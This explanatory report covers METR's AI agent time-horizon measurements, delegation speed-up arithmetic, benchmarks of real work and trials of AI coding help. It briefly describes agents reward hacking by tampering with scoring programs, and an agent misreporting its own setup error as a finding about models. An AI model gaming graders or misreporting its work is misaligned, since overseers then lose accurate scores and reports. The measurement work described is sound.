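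Now suppose that one of the agent's runs on the 15-minute task fails because the agent overlooked an instruction. The steep curve that fitted before made such a failure extremely unlikely, so the best fit is now a much flatter curve. The 80% horizon falls to a little over 4 hours. But the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, rises by almost two thirds to 23 hours, longer than any of the tasks, even though the agent did worse.

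Something similar happened with Opus 4.6, which occasionally failed very easy tasks. When Barry changed all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Barry also tried other curves, and reasonable choices lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

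A curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on task families that Barry had left out of the fit. This suggests that METR has too little data to estimate a separate steepness for each model, which would be one reason to trust the 80% horizons less than the 50% horizons.

Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. The confidence intervals already include this uncertainty and often extend by a factor of 2 in both directions. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Leaving them out changes most 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but the horizon for Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a handful of tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On four of these, Opus 4.5 had passed 0 to 50% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 passed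 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. More likely, Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimization problems, in which case the suite's mix of tasks gave it a longer horizon than another mix would have.

An earlier critique, *How to game the METR plot*, found a gap of this kind in the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model passed about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its fitted 50% horizon was less than an hour because it passed nothing between two and four hours. That range had only six samples, most of them from cybersecurity contests. The author suspected that the model was weak at cybersecurity, perhaps by design, since AI companies treat that skill as a hazard. Whatever the cause, those six samples lowered the horizon of a model that might have done well at other kinds of two-hour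 tasks.

An agent's measured time horizon also depends on what counts as a pass. Agents sometimes get a good score by breaking the rules, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, an agent may tamper with the scoring program instead of solving the problem. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then decide whether to change the score. If the stronger invented agent had earned its three passes on sixteen-hour tasks this way, counting them as fails would cut its 50% horizon from about 14 hours to 8. Neither figure is obviously right, because the first relies on passes the agent got by cheating, and the second relies on the assumption that it would have failed had it followed the rules.

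### Whether every doubling is the same step

METR's curve also relies on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together, based on which students got which questions right. In their version the students are 26 AI models and the questions are METR's 228 tasks. They let the relation between human time and difficulty take whatever shape fitted best, provided that longer tasks never became easier on average.

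Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results on unseen task families better than a METR-style curve on all twelve accuracy measures they used. The differences were small, and for most individual models they could have been due to chance. The new curve mainly changed the horizons of GPT-4-era models, which were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two curves are nearly the same. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

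Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these ability estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizon estimates did. METR's chart may therefore show models' general ability at software tasks more accurately than it shows their time horizons in hours.

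The flat stretch is now mostly of historical interest, but there could be others. None of the 228 tasks takes a person more than about 30 hours. The longest horizons now have to be measured beyond that length, and nobody has established how difficulty changes there. If a task that takes a person a week is hardly more difficult for agents than one that takes a day, horizons could jump from a day to a week with little improvement in the models. If it is far more difficult, horizons could stall for a while even as models keep improving at the same rate.

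## From success on short tasks to time saved on long ones

A time horizon is the task length at which an agent fails half the time. But someone deciding whether to delegate a task needs to know how likely the agent is to succeed at that particular task, which may be much shorter or longer than the horizon. She also needs to know how much of her own time she will spend explaining the job, checking the result and sometimes redoing the work.

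### A half-life for agents

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple way to get the first figure. Suppose an agent has to get every step of a task right, and its risk of failing is the same in every minute of the task, counted in human working time. Its chance of success then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length. That length is the 50% horizon T, and for a task of length t:

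P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

The same formula describes radioactive decay, with T as the half-life. Under this formula, an agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work has only a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task, because it has to succeed on both days.

An agent with a 40-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 40 × log₂(1/0.8) hours, or about 13 hours. For 99% success, the same calculation gives about 35 minutes. The agent's chance of completing a month of work (about 167 hours) is 2^(−167/40), or about 6%.

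Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Constant failure rates also fit the results of some controlled tests well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers 10,664 agent runs, and a constant failure rate per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the other eight, the success rate stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then collapsed.

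### Why the failure rate seems to fall

The half-life model gives all tasks of the same length the same chance of success. METR's data contradict this, since GPT-5 got the same result on every run for about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon.

This makes second attempts less useful. Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, never succeeds on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its overall success rate is 50%. But after one failure, a second attempt succeeds only one time in six, because most failures come from tasks the agent can't do.

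The shape of the curve is also in doubt. A constant failure rate implies an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizons that METR measured were only about a fifth as long. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

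With k = 1 this is the half-life model, and with k below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The best-fitting k was about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. The table applies these values to a 40-hour horizon.

| k | 80% success at | 99% success at | Success on a 167-hour month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 6% |
| 0.6 (agents) | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 20% |
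| 0.37 (people) | 1.9 hours | 1.5 seconds | 31% |

A lower k means better results on very long tasks and worse results on short ones. The 1.5-second figure is unreliable because it comes from the far end of the curve, where there is little data. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than this one and puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher.

A k below 1 also doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 hours and the other, easier half have a half-life of 160 hours. The agent then succeeds on 73% of ten-hour tasks. The half-life formula would predict 28% on forty-hour tasks, but the true figure is 45%, because nearly all the successes at that length are on the easier tasks. The failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task.

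*Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that METR's curve can't show whether failure rates fall, stay constant or rise within each task when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks differ in difficulty. The paper's reanalysis of METR's repeated runs found no sign of falling rates and pointed to rising rates for several of the strongest models.

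But that reanalysis assumes the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, and the paper's own experiments show this can be false. In one, the small open model Qwen3-8B did chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the chain ended there, and in 72% when the same chain continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second open model showed a similar effect. Agents on real projects may behave differently, but success on short tasks could overstate how well an agent does even the start of a long one.

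### Recovering from mistakes

In the half-life model, any mistake makes the agent fail the task. If the agent instead repairs a fraction r of these mistakes, its failure rate falls to (1 − r) times the old rate, and its horizon grows from T to T/(1 − r). An agent with a 40-hour horizon that learned to repair half of these mistakes would have an 80-hour horizon, even if it made as many mistakes as before. If it repaired 90% of them, its horizon would be 400 hours, and its chance of completing a month of work would rise from 6% to 75%.

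In 2025, Ord took the good fit of a constant failure rate as a hint that agents were poor at recovering from errors. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would give less than 1%. People may be better than agents at correcting earlier errors, but Ord points out that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a revised version of METR's first time-horizon paper, compares failed runs of an early GPT-4 model with those of a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked.

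### Reliability of 99%

A 50% success rate is too low for much of the work people would like to hand over to AI. In a METR note of January 2026, Thomas Kwa says that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because failures are damaging and hard to spot. But METR can't measure a 99% horizon with its current tasks. Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake in their setup, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

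Even 80% horizons may be less certain than they look. The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and concludes that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at about the same pace as the 50% horizon, as the 80% horizon has. If they do, the 99% horizon will take years to reach the current 50% horizon's length. Under the half-life model, the 50% horizon is about 70 times as long as the 99% horizon, a gap of six doublings, or 22 months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months. With k = 0.6, the gap is ten doublings, or about three years. Forecasts for work that needs dependable agents should therefore allow for a delay of years after the 50% horizon reaches the required length, though the exact number is uncertain.

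### The delegation sum

Suppose an engineer gives an agent a task that would take her H hours. She spends c hours instructing it and checking the result. With probability p the result is good, and otherwise she does the whole task herself. Her expected time is:

c + (1 − p) × H

For a four-hour task with a 50% chance of success and one hour of instructing and checking, her expected time is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 hours. She works 4/3, or 1.33, times as fast as she would without AI. This speed-up is on a fixed task, so it counts towards uplift on old tasks and doesn't include the value of what she does with the hour she saves.

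The table shows how the speed-up on the four-hour task depends on both quantities.

| Instructing and checking | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.78 | 3.81 | 13.8 |
| 1 hour | 1.33 | 2.22 | 3.85 |
| 2 hours | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.96 |

Delegating saves time only if c is less than p × H. With two hours of checking and a 50% chance of success, she saves no time, and with three hours she would be slower than without AI. The speed-up also can't exceed H/c, so with two hours of checking, even a perfect agent would only double her speed.

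*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied this calculation to a benchmark that OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. On 220 of its tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average, and a reviewer took 109 minutes to assess a draft. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, some 90 times faster than the expert, and reviewers preferred it to the expert's work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61%, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is a speed-up of only 1.12. For the older GPT-4o the speed-up was 0.87, so trying it first would have slowed the expert down.

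If the expert asks GPT-5 for new drafts until one is good enough, the speed-up rises to 1.39. That figure assumes every draft has the same 39% chance of being good enough, which is optimistic if most failures come from tasks the model can't do. But Patwardhan and colleagues note that experts would improve their instructions after a failure and get faster at reviewing.

It is also too pessimistic to assume that every losing draft must be redone from scratch. Other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing drafts as acceptable but not as good as the human version. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recalculates the speed-up for different repair times. It roughly triples, from 1.12 if every losing draft needs a full redo to 3.56 if repairs take no time.

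### Errors that slip through

The calculation assumes that the engineer notices every failure. A less careful engineer would finish sooner but leave mistakes for someone else to deal with. Lijo models how long a person should check, given that each further minute is less likely to turn up an error. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, but wastes ten hours if missed. The best checking time is then about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts contain an error and under a minute when 1% do. Checking isn't worthwhile if the error rate is below 0.85%.

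In this model, the reviewer saves time when the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, but 0.85% of the finished work still contains an error because she checks the better agent's work less. She would need to see about 350 drafts in a row without an error to be confident that she could stop checking.

Misplaced trust can lead reviewers to skip checks and miss errors. Lijo ran an experiment in which AI reviewers checked financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. Reviewers given the true error rate let no errors through. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, 29 of 40 reviews involved no checking, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Measuring only time would have made the reviewers given the 3% rate look more productive. The experiment used a single AI model as reviewer and doesn't show how people would behave.

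### Splitting a long task into checked parts

Checking a long task in stages can change the estimated speed-up considerably. Suppose an agent with a 40-hour horizon and a constant failure rate attempts a 40-hour task, and the engineer spends five hours instructing it and checking its work. Her expected time is 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 25 hours, a speed-up of 1.6.

Now suppose she divides the task into five eight-hour parts and spends one hour on each. The same agent's chance of success on each part is 2^(−8/40), or 87%, and when it fails she redoes eight hours of work rather than forty. Her expected time is 5 × (1 + 0.13 × 8), or about 10 hours, which is a speed-up of 3.9.

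The gain from splitting the task is smaller if the failure rate falls within a task, because each part begins with the riskiest stretch. With k = 0.6, the agent's chance of completing an eight-hour part is 77%, and the speed-up is 2.8. But the arithmetic experiment suggests that splitting has an extra benefit. When Qwen3-8B was given the correct result of step 24 and started the remaining 24 steps as a new task, its error rate was about as low as on a 24-step chain.

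All of this requires parts that someone can check separately. METR's long tasks don't divide easily into independent pieces, and research often doesn't either, because a flawed choice of experiment may pass every check until the results come in.

### Why doubling the horizon doesn't double the work automated

Under the half-life model, a longer horizon helps most on tasks whose length is not far from the horizon. For the four-hour task with one hour of instructing and checking, a four-hour horizon gives a speed-up of 1.33. Horizons of 8, 16 and 32 hours give 1.84, 2.44 and 3.0, and no horizon gives more than 4. On a 40-hour task, doubling the horizon from four hours to eight raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 3%, which makes almost no difference to someone delegating the whole task.

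The engineer could also use the better agent for longer tasks. But if an eight-hour task takes two hours to explain and check, an agent with an eight-hour horizon speeds it up by a factor of only 1.33, the same as before. Kwa expects a worse result, because an agent with twice the horizon may need help half as often but will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer.

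Kwa says that converting horizons into a research speed-up would require measuring how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand, for tasks of various lengths and agents with various horizons. Measuring this would require detailed records, such as screen recordings or logs from coding tools.

### Two simulated days with 200-hour agents

Without such records, METR tried simulating future work. Kwa (2026) describes a two-hour exercise in March 2026 in which a manager and two researchers pretended to have agents with a 200-hour time horizon, about 17 times that of the best models then available. They assumed that the agents would succeed 80% of the time on 40-hour tasks that were as easy to verify as METR's test tasks, and that everyone else still had the technology of February 2026. Kwa decided how well the agents did on less verifiable work.

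The players worked on their actual priorities and logged in a shared spreadsheet what they and their agents did each hour. They got through two simulated days, and most estimated that they had done one to two weeks of work. That is 3 to 5 times their pace in February 2026, when they already had capable agents, so it doesn't measure the uplift over working without AI.

If a 17-fold longer horizon makes people 3 times faster, speed is roughly proportional to the horizon raised to the power of 0.39, so each doubling of the horizon makes them about 1.3 times faster. With the players' higher estimate of 5 times, each doubling would make them about 1.5 times faster. Kwa warns against relying much on the number, because optimism about the imagined agents could have inflated it and it would vary between teams. The exercise also relied on Kwa's own judgment of what such agents could do, so it is better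 evidence about where the players got stuck than about how fast they would be.

They were mostly held up by having to understand what the agents had produced, decide what to do next and wait for other people. Overnight, the agents could do perhaps 200 hours' worth of human work, but only on suitable tasks, such as improving a well-defined score. Kwa sketched a future METR project that takes 42 days and includes only about eight hours of agent work, not counting running the tests. The rest of the time goes to experiments, data collection from contractors, and reviews by METR's leadership and an AI company.

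Kwa expects people to adapt by running several projects at once. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, thought agents could also shorten the wait by predicting a reviewer's comments or a survey's results, so researchers could improve a draft before sending it out.

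## Whether test scores hold up in messy real work

The speed-ups in the delegation calculation depend on an agent's chance of success, and the best estimates of that chance come from test tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, well specified and scored by a program, while real work is usually messier. The table compares an invented test task with a similar job in a laboratory.

| Feature | Test task | Laboratory job |
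|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make this script run twice as fast | Find out why the last three training runs disappointed |
| Context | The instructions contain everything | Half of it is in old messages and colleagues' heads |
| Check | A program times the script | A colleague decides weeks later whether the explanation holds |
| Other people | None | Two teams want the same machines |

Test designers have good reasons to prefer the middle column. Clear, self-contained tasks are fair to both agents and people, and automatic scoring lets METR do about a thousand runs for each new model. But to apply the scores to research, a forecaster has to know how much success falls as work gets messier, and whether that drop shrinks as models improve.

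### Scoring the mess

In 2025 METR scored its longer tasks for messiness, giving one point for each of 16 features. These included mistakes that can't be undone, an environment that changes while the agent works, real-time coordination, and information that the agent has to seek out. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8. METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

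For each extra point of messiness, agents' success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than a task's length alone would predict. Near the middle of a typical METR curve, making a task 45% longer lowers the success rate by about the same amount. If every extra point kept having that effect, the time horizon for tasks as messy as a research paper would be between a ninth and an eightieth of the horizon for METR's average task. This gives only a rough idea of how large the gap could be, because it extrapolates far beyond the tasks in the data, which all scored 8 or less.

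### What a newcomer doesn't know

Missing context reduces the value of an agent's success as well as its chance of succeeding. When METR gave contractors some issues from its codebase, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, if an agent completes a fix that would take a contractor two hours, it saves the maintainer only 7 to 24 minutes, minus the time she spends explaining the job.

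An AI can be unable to do even a very short task without the right context. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* goes through emails its author received and asks why people wrote them without using AI. To reply about a possible job, an AI would need to know whether the person wants the job and when they are free. To follow up on a project, it would need to know what was said in an earlier conversation. Access to a calendar and old messages would provide some of this context, but the person may never have written down whether they want the job.

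### Passing the tests and passing review

Automatic checks cover only some of what people want from a piece of work. In 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks. METR read four of the passing attempts in full and judged none of them ready to merge into the project. Typical problems were missing tests and poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to finish such a change, about a third of the time people had taken to do the whole task. The passing code was therefore useful, but much less so than if 38% of the tasks had been finished.

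A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, followed in March 2026. It examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects that uses automated tests to grade an agent's proposed fix. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. On average, the share they would have merged was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the automatic grader, as daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* reports.

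Maintainers are also inconsistent, so they would have rejected some of those changes no matter who wrote them. To correct for this, METR had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. After this correction, maintainers still wouldn't have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* gives a range of half to two thirds, depending on the model.

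Some rejections were for poor code quality, which a quick revision might fix. Other rejected changes broke unrelated code or failed at their main purpose, even though they had passed the tests. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, so METR does not call the result a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current ones may do better.

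The correction matters a great deal to someone delegating work. In the delegation calculation, the engineer spends one hour instructing the AI and checking its work on a four-hour task. If the AI succeeds 60% of the time, she works 4 / (1 + 0.4 × 4), or 1.54, times as fast as she would without it. If only half of those successes are good enough to use, the speed-up falls to 4 / (1 + 0.7 × 4), or 1.05. This assumes she redoes every rejected change from scratch, which is too pessimistic if most need only half an hour of repair.

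### Weeks of work with an exact specification

Agents can complete long projects when the goal is exact and the result can be checked exactly. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI, an agent can run a program but can't see its source code, and it has to write a new program that produces the same output. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI guessed that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to do the same.

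METR had measured a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for the same model, while even two working weeks are 80 hours. One success doesn't establish a horizon, and the model may have seen gotree's public source code in training. This kind of project also suits an agent unusually well, because the agent can settle any question about what the new program should do by running the old one. It can compare outputs thousands of times, and it never has to decide what is worth building or ask anyone what they meant.

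MirrorCode suggests that length alone is a smaller obstacle than METR's time horizons imply. It provides little evidence about research projects of the same length, because they have no finished version to copy.

### Tasks that require judgment

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that have no such reference. In one, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

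Designing evaluations and scoring arguments are both important for automating research. Designing an evaluation means choosing what is worth measuring and foreseeing how the measurement could be misleading. Scoring arguments means telling good reasoning from bad without an answer key, as a researcher does when reading a colleague's proposal.

The models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This seems at odds with the report that none of the designs was useful, though a design can come close to an acceptable standard without anyone wanting to run it. Verbal ratings also have no natural unit, so nobody can say whether going from "clearly below" to "borderline" corresponds to two doublings of a time horizon or six.

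### Epoch AI's own work

Another approach is to give agents an organisation's existing work and hold them to its usual standard. Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho describes trying this with his own job in *How close is AI to taking my job*. The agents failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, extended the test to tasks from across the institute, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI graded the results against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. In October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

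A model with that score may be much further from replacing an employee than the score makes it seem. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of these pieces of work if a person had submitted them. They also suspect that the models met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

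A missed requirement can do serious damage. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so strictly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up might have believed it. To find the mistake, they would have had to check the setup and the individual runs.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and Astra fell short even though they were at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

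A simple calculation shows why an agent can score well on average yet finish almost no work. Suppose a piece of work has ten requirements, and the agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Work that meets all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real failures cluster in the harder pieces of work, so the share of finished work at 65% would probably be higher than 1%. But the general pattern should hold, so automation can seem to stall for a long time and then come quickly. This has already happened with one of Epoch AI's tasks, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable one on the first try most of the time, so Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

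### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree

Two benchmarks of paid work give very different impressions of how close agents are to professionals. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that reviewers rated GPT-5.2's output as good as or better than the expert's on 71% of tasks in its GDPval benchmark. In March 2026, it reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, such as animation, architecture and game design. When it launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard, according to the newsletter AiBL. GPT-5 completed 1.7%, although reviewers had rated its work as good as or better than the expert's on 39% of GDPval tasks. These results are more than a year old and don't show what the latest agents can do. *Your AI agent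 isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) reports that agents still rarely meet professional standards on a newer Scale AI benchmark.

Much of the difference comes from how people score the work. GDPval's reviewers compare two pieces of work and say which is better, so an imperfect draft can beat an expert's imperfect work. The Remote Labor Index's reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the whole project. In nearly 46% of the failures the work was below professional quality, and in about 36% it was incomplete.

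The projects are also longer, averaging about 29 hours of human work compared with under 7 for GDPval. If GPT-5's 39% fell with project length along the k = 0.6 curve that fits METR's data, it would be about 10% at 29 hours. That is still six times the observed 1.7%, so length probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

GDPval tasks also mostly end in documents, spreadsheets and slides, and they come with detailed instructions and the necessary files. Many freelance projects end in video, sound or 3D models, which are harder for language models to make and inspect. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* notes that language models lost to experts on GDPval mainly because they formatted results badly or didn't follow instructions exactly. Developers can fix these problems fairly quickly, and the rapid rise in GDPval scores since then suggests that they did.

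Neither GDPval nor GDPx has the right mix of work for AI research. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) criticizes GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, since the strongest models matter most in a few fields where people will pay for them. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 such fields, including AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so extrapolating from its overall score to that field would be misleading.

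Both benchmarks leave out most of the contact with other people that real jobs involve. A freelancer can ask what the client meant, and an employee has to persuade colleagues, wait for approval and revise. No test described here measures how well agents do these things.

### A constant lag or a widening gap

Agents almost certainly do worse at messy work, but the evidence is much less clear on whether they are improving at it as fast as their test scores are rising.

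On one view, messiness divides the time horizon by a roughly constant factor. An agent with a 40-hour horizon on clean tasks might have a 4-hour horizon on messy ones, and both would double together. Messy work then follows the same trend with a fixed delay. For a factor of 10, the delay is 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

METR's early results support this view. When it split its 2025 tasks by messiness, agents had improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. METR also estimated horizons in other fields that year. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks, but they grew at a similar rate. Tesla's driver-assistance system was an exception, with a horizon that doubled only about 0.6 times a year.

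However, the messier tasks in METR's suite and the computer-use benchmarks all had automatic scoring. These results show that agents can improve equally fast on tasks of very different difficulty when a program can check the answer, but they don't show whether the same is true of work that a program can't check.

On the other view, that distinction is crucial because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the successful ones more likely. This works well for code and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined and may take months to confirm. If most recent progress comes from this kind of training, models will improve more slowly at work without quick, reliable feedback, and the gap will widen.

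Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits this explanation. It finds faster progress on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems that models solve without external tools, showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it and could have missed a change. The merge study also found weak evidence that maintainers' ratings were rising more slowly than benchmark scores.

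*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest claim that the gap between test scores and real work is widening. Naam compares time horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index with figures from OpenAI and Google about their own staff's work. For the same models at 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models on September 1, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

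These ratios are less reliable than they look. Naam's comparison takes the long horizons, which METR didn't measure, from a formula that converts one index into another, so an error in the formula could look like a gap between tests and reality. Naam also lists an objection to the internal figures, which is that some of the tasks staff give to agents may be impossible.

Even a small share of impossible tasks greatly shortens an agent's 80% horizon. Suppose an agent can't do 15% of its tasks, however short, because it lacks permission to use some system. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it has to succeed at 94% of the others. For an agent whose 80% horizon would otherwise be a fifth of its 50% horizon, this makes the 80% horizon five times shorter, while the 50% horizon falls by only about a third. A company might fix such a problem in a week by changing permissions, without improving the model.

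The explanation based on training also has a weak point, because skills that models learn from checkable problems, such as noticing a contradiction or trying another approach, may carry over to work that no program can check. Developers can also have another model grade such work against a rubric and train on the grades. The results depend on how well that model grades, so the models' poor scoring of philosophical arguments is some evidence against this approach.

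### What would tell them apart

Telling a constant lag from a widening gap requires repeated measurements. Suppose the horizon on clean tasks is now 10 times the horizon on messy work and doubles every 3.6 months. If both horizons grow at the same rate, the ratio will still be 10 in 18 months. If the messy horizon doubles only every 7.2 months, the ratio will be about 57. After six months, though, that slower growth would have raised the ratio only to about 18, and METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of 2 in both directions. A comparison over a few months, like Naam's from June to October, is therefore weak evidence unless the measurements are unusually precise.

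The most informative experiment would give the same tasks to old and new models and score every result twice, once by a program and once by experts who don't know which model produced it. Researchers could repeat the merge study this way with current agents, the same maintainers and a round of comments. A useful variation would compare tasks that only people can judge with tasks that a program can check but developers haven't trained on. If progress is slow on both, the cause may be a lack of attention from developers rather than a lack of automatic checks.

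Such a study would have to keep the tasks that models have already mastered. Epoch AI removed the basic chart task from its evaluation once Fable 5.1 could do it, which is sensible for a test of what remains to be automated. But if evaluators remove each task as models master it, the average score can stay flat while models take over more of the work. The study would also need enough long tasks, or scores on clean tasks would reach their ceiling and scores on messy tasks would seem to catch up.

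Expert judgment is slow and expensive, and experts' standards can drift as they get used to better models. Matt Putz, who co-wrote METR's November update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. Until someone has measured them, a forecast for research as a whole should include both possibilities. It should give a constant lag more weight for work with quick feedback, such as coding and running experiments, than for deciding what to study.

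## What randomized trials of AI assistance have found

Randomized trials directly measure how much sooner people finish their work when they use AI, which an agent's success rate doesn't show, even on messy work. Two of the best-known trials of AI for programming reached opposite results. AI more than doubled people's speed in the lab study, where participants did an exercise that the researchers chose. It slowed people down in the field study, where they did their own work.

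Both trials tested tools that are now far out of date, so neither figure applies to current agents. The reasons for the gap still matter because the same differences in task, setting and measurement affect new trials.

### One exercise for everyone

For the lab trial in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They randomly chose 45 to receive GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as people type. The other 50 could search the web but had no Copilot. The researchers timed each participant from copying the starting files until the program first passed all twelve automatic tests, and paid more for faster work.

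Thirty-five people in each group finished. They averaged 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. That is 55.8% less time, so the Copilot group worked 1/(1 − 0.558), or 2.26, times as fast. The 95% confidence interval for the time reduction is 21% to 89%, equivalent to working 1.3 to 9 times as fast.

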